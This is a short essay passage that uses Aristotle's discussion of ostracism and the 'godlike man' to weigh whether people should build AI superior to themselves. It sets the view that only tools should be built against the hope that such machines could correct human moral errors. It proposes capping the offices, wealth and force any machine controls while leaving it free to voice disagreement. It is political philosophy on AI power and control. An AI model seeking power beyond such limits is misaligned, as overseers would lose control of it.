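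Aristotle thought it better to design a constitution that never needs ostracism than to ostracize people. This advice does not help with a godlike man, because a city does not decide whether he is born, and a city that exists for the sake of virtue cannot sensibly try to prevent him. People do decide whether to build a superior machine. Ober and Tasioulas would have them build only tools. Forethought's essay suggests the objection that this would give up a chance to correct moral errors people cannot see for themselves. Aristotle's advice in Book V may allow for both concerns. His lawgiver keeps anyone from becoming too powerful through money or friends, but does not limit how good a citizen may become. On the same principle, people could limit the offices, wealth and force that any machine controls, while leaving it free to tell them when it thinks they are wrong.
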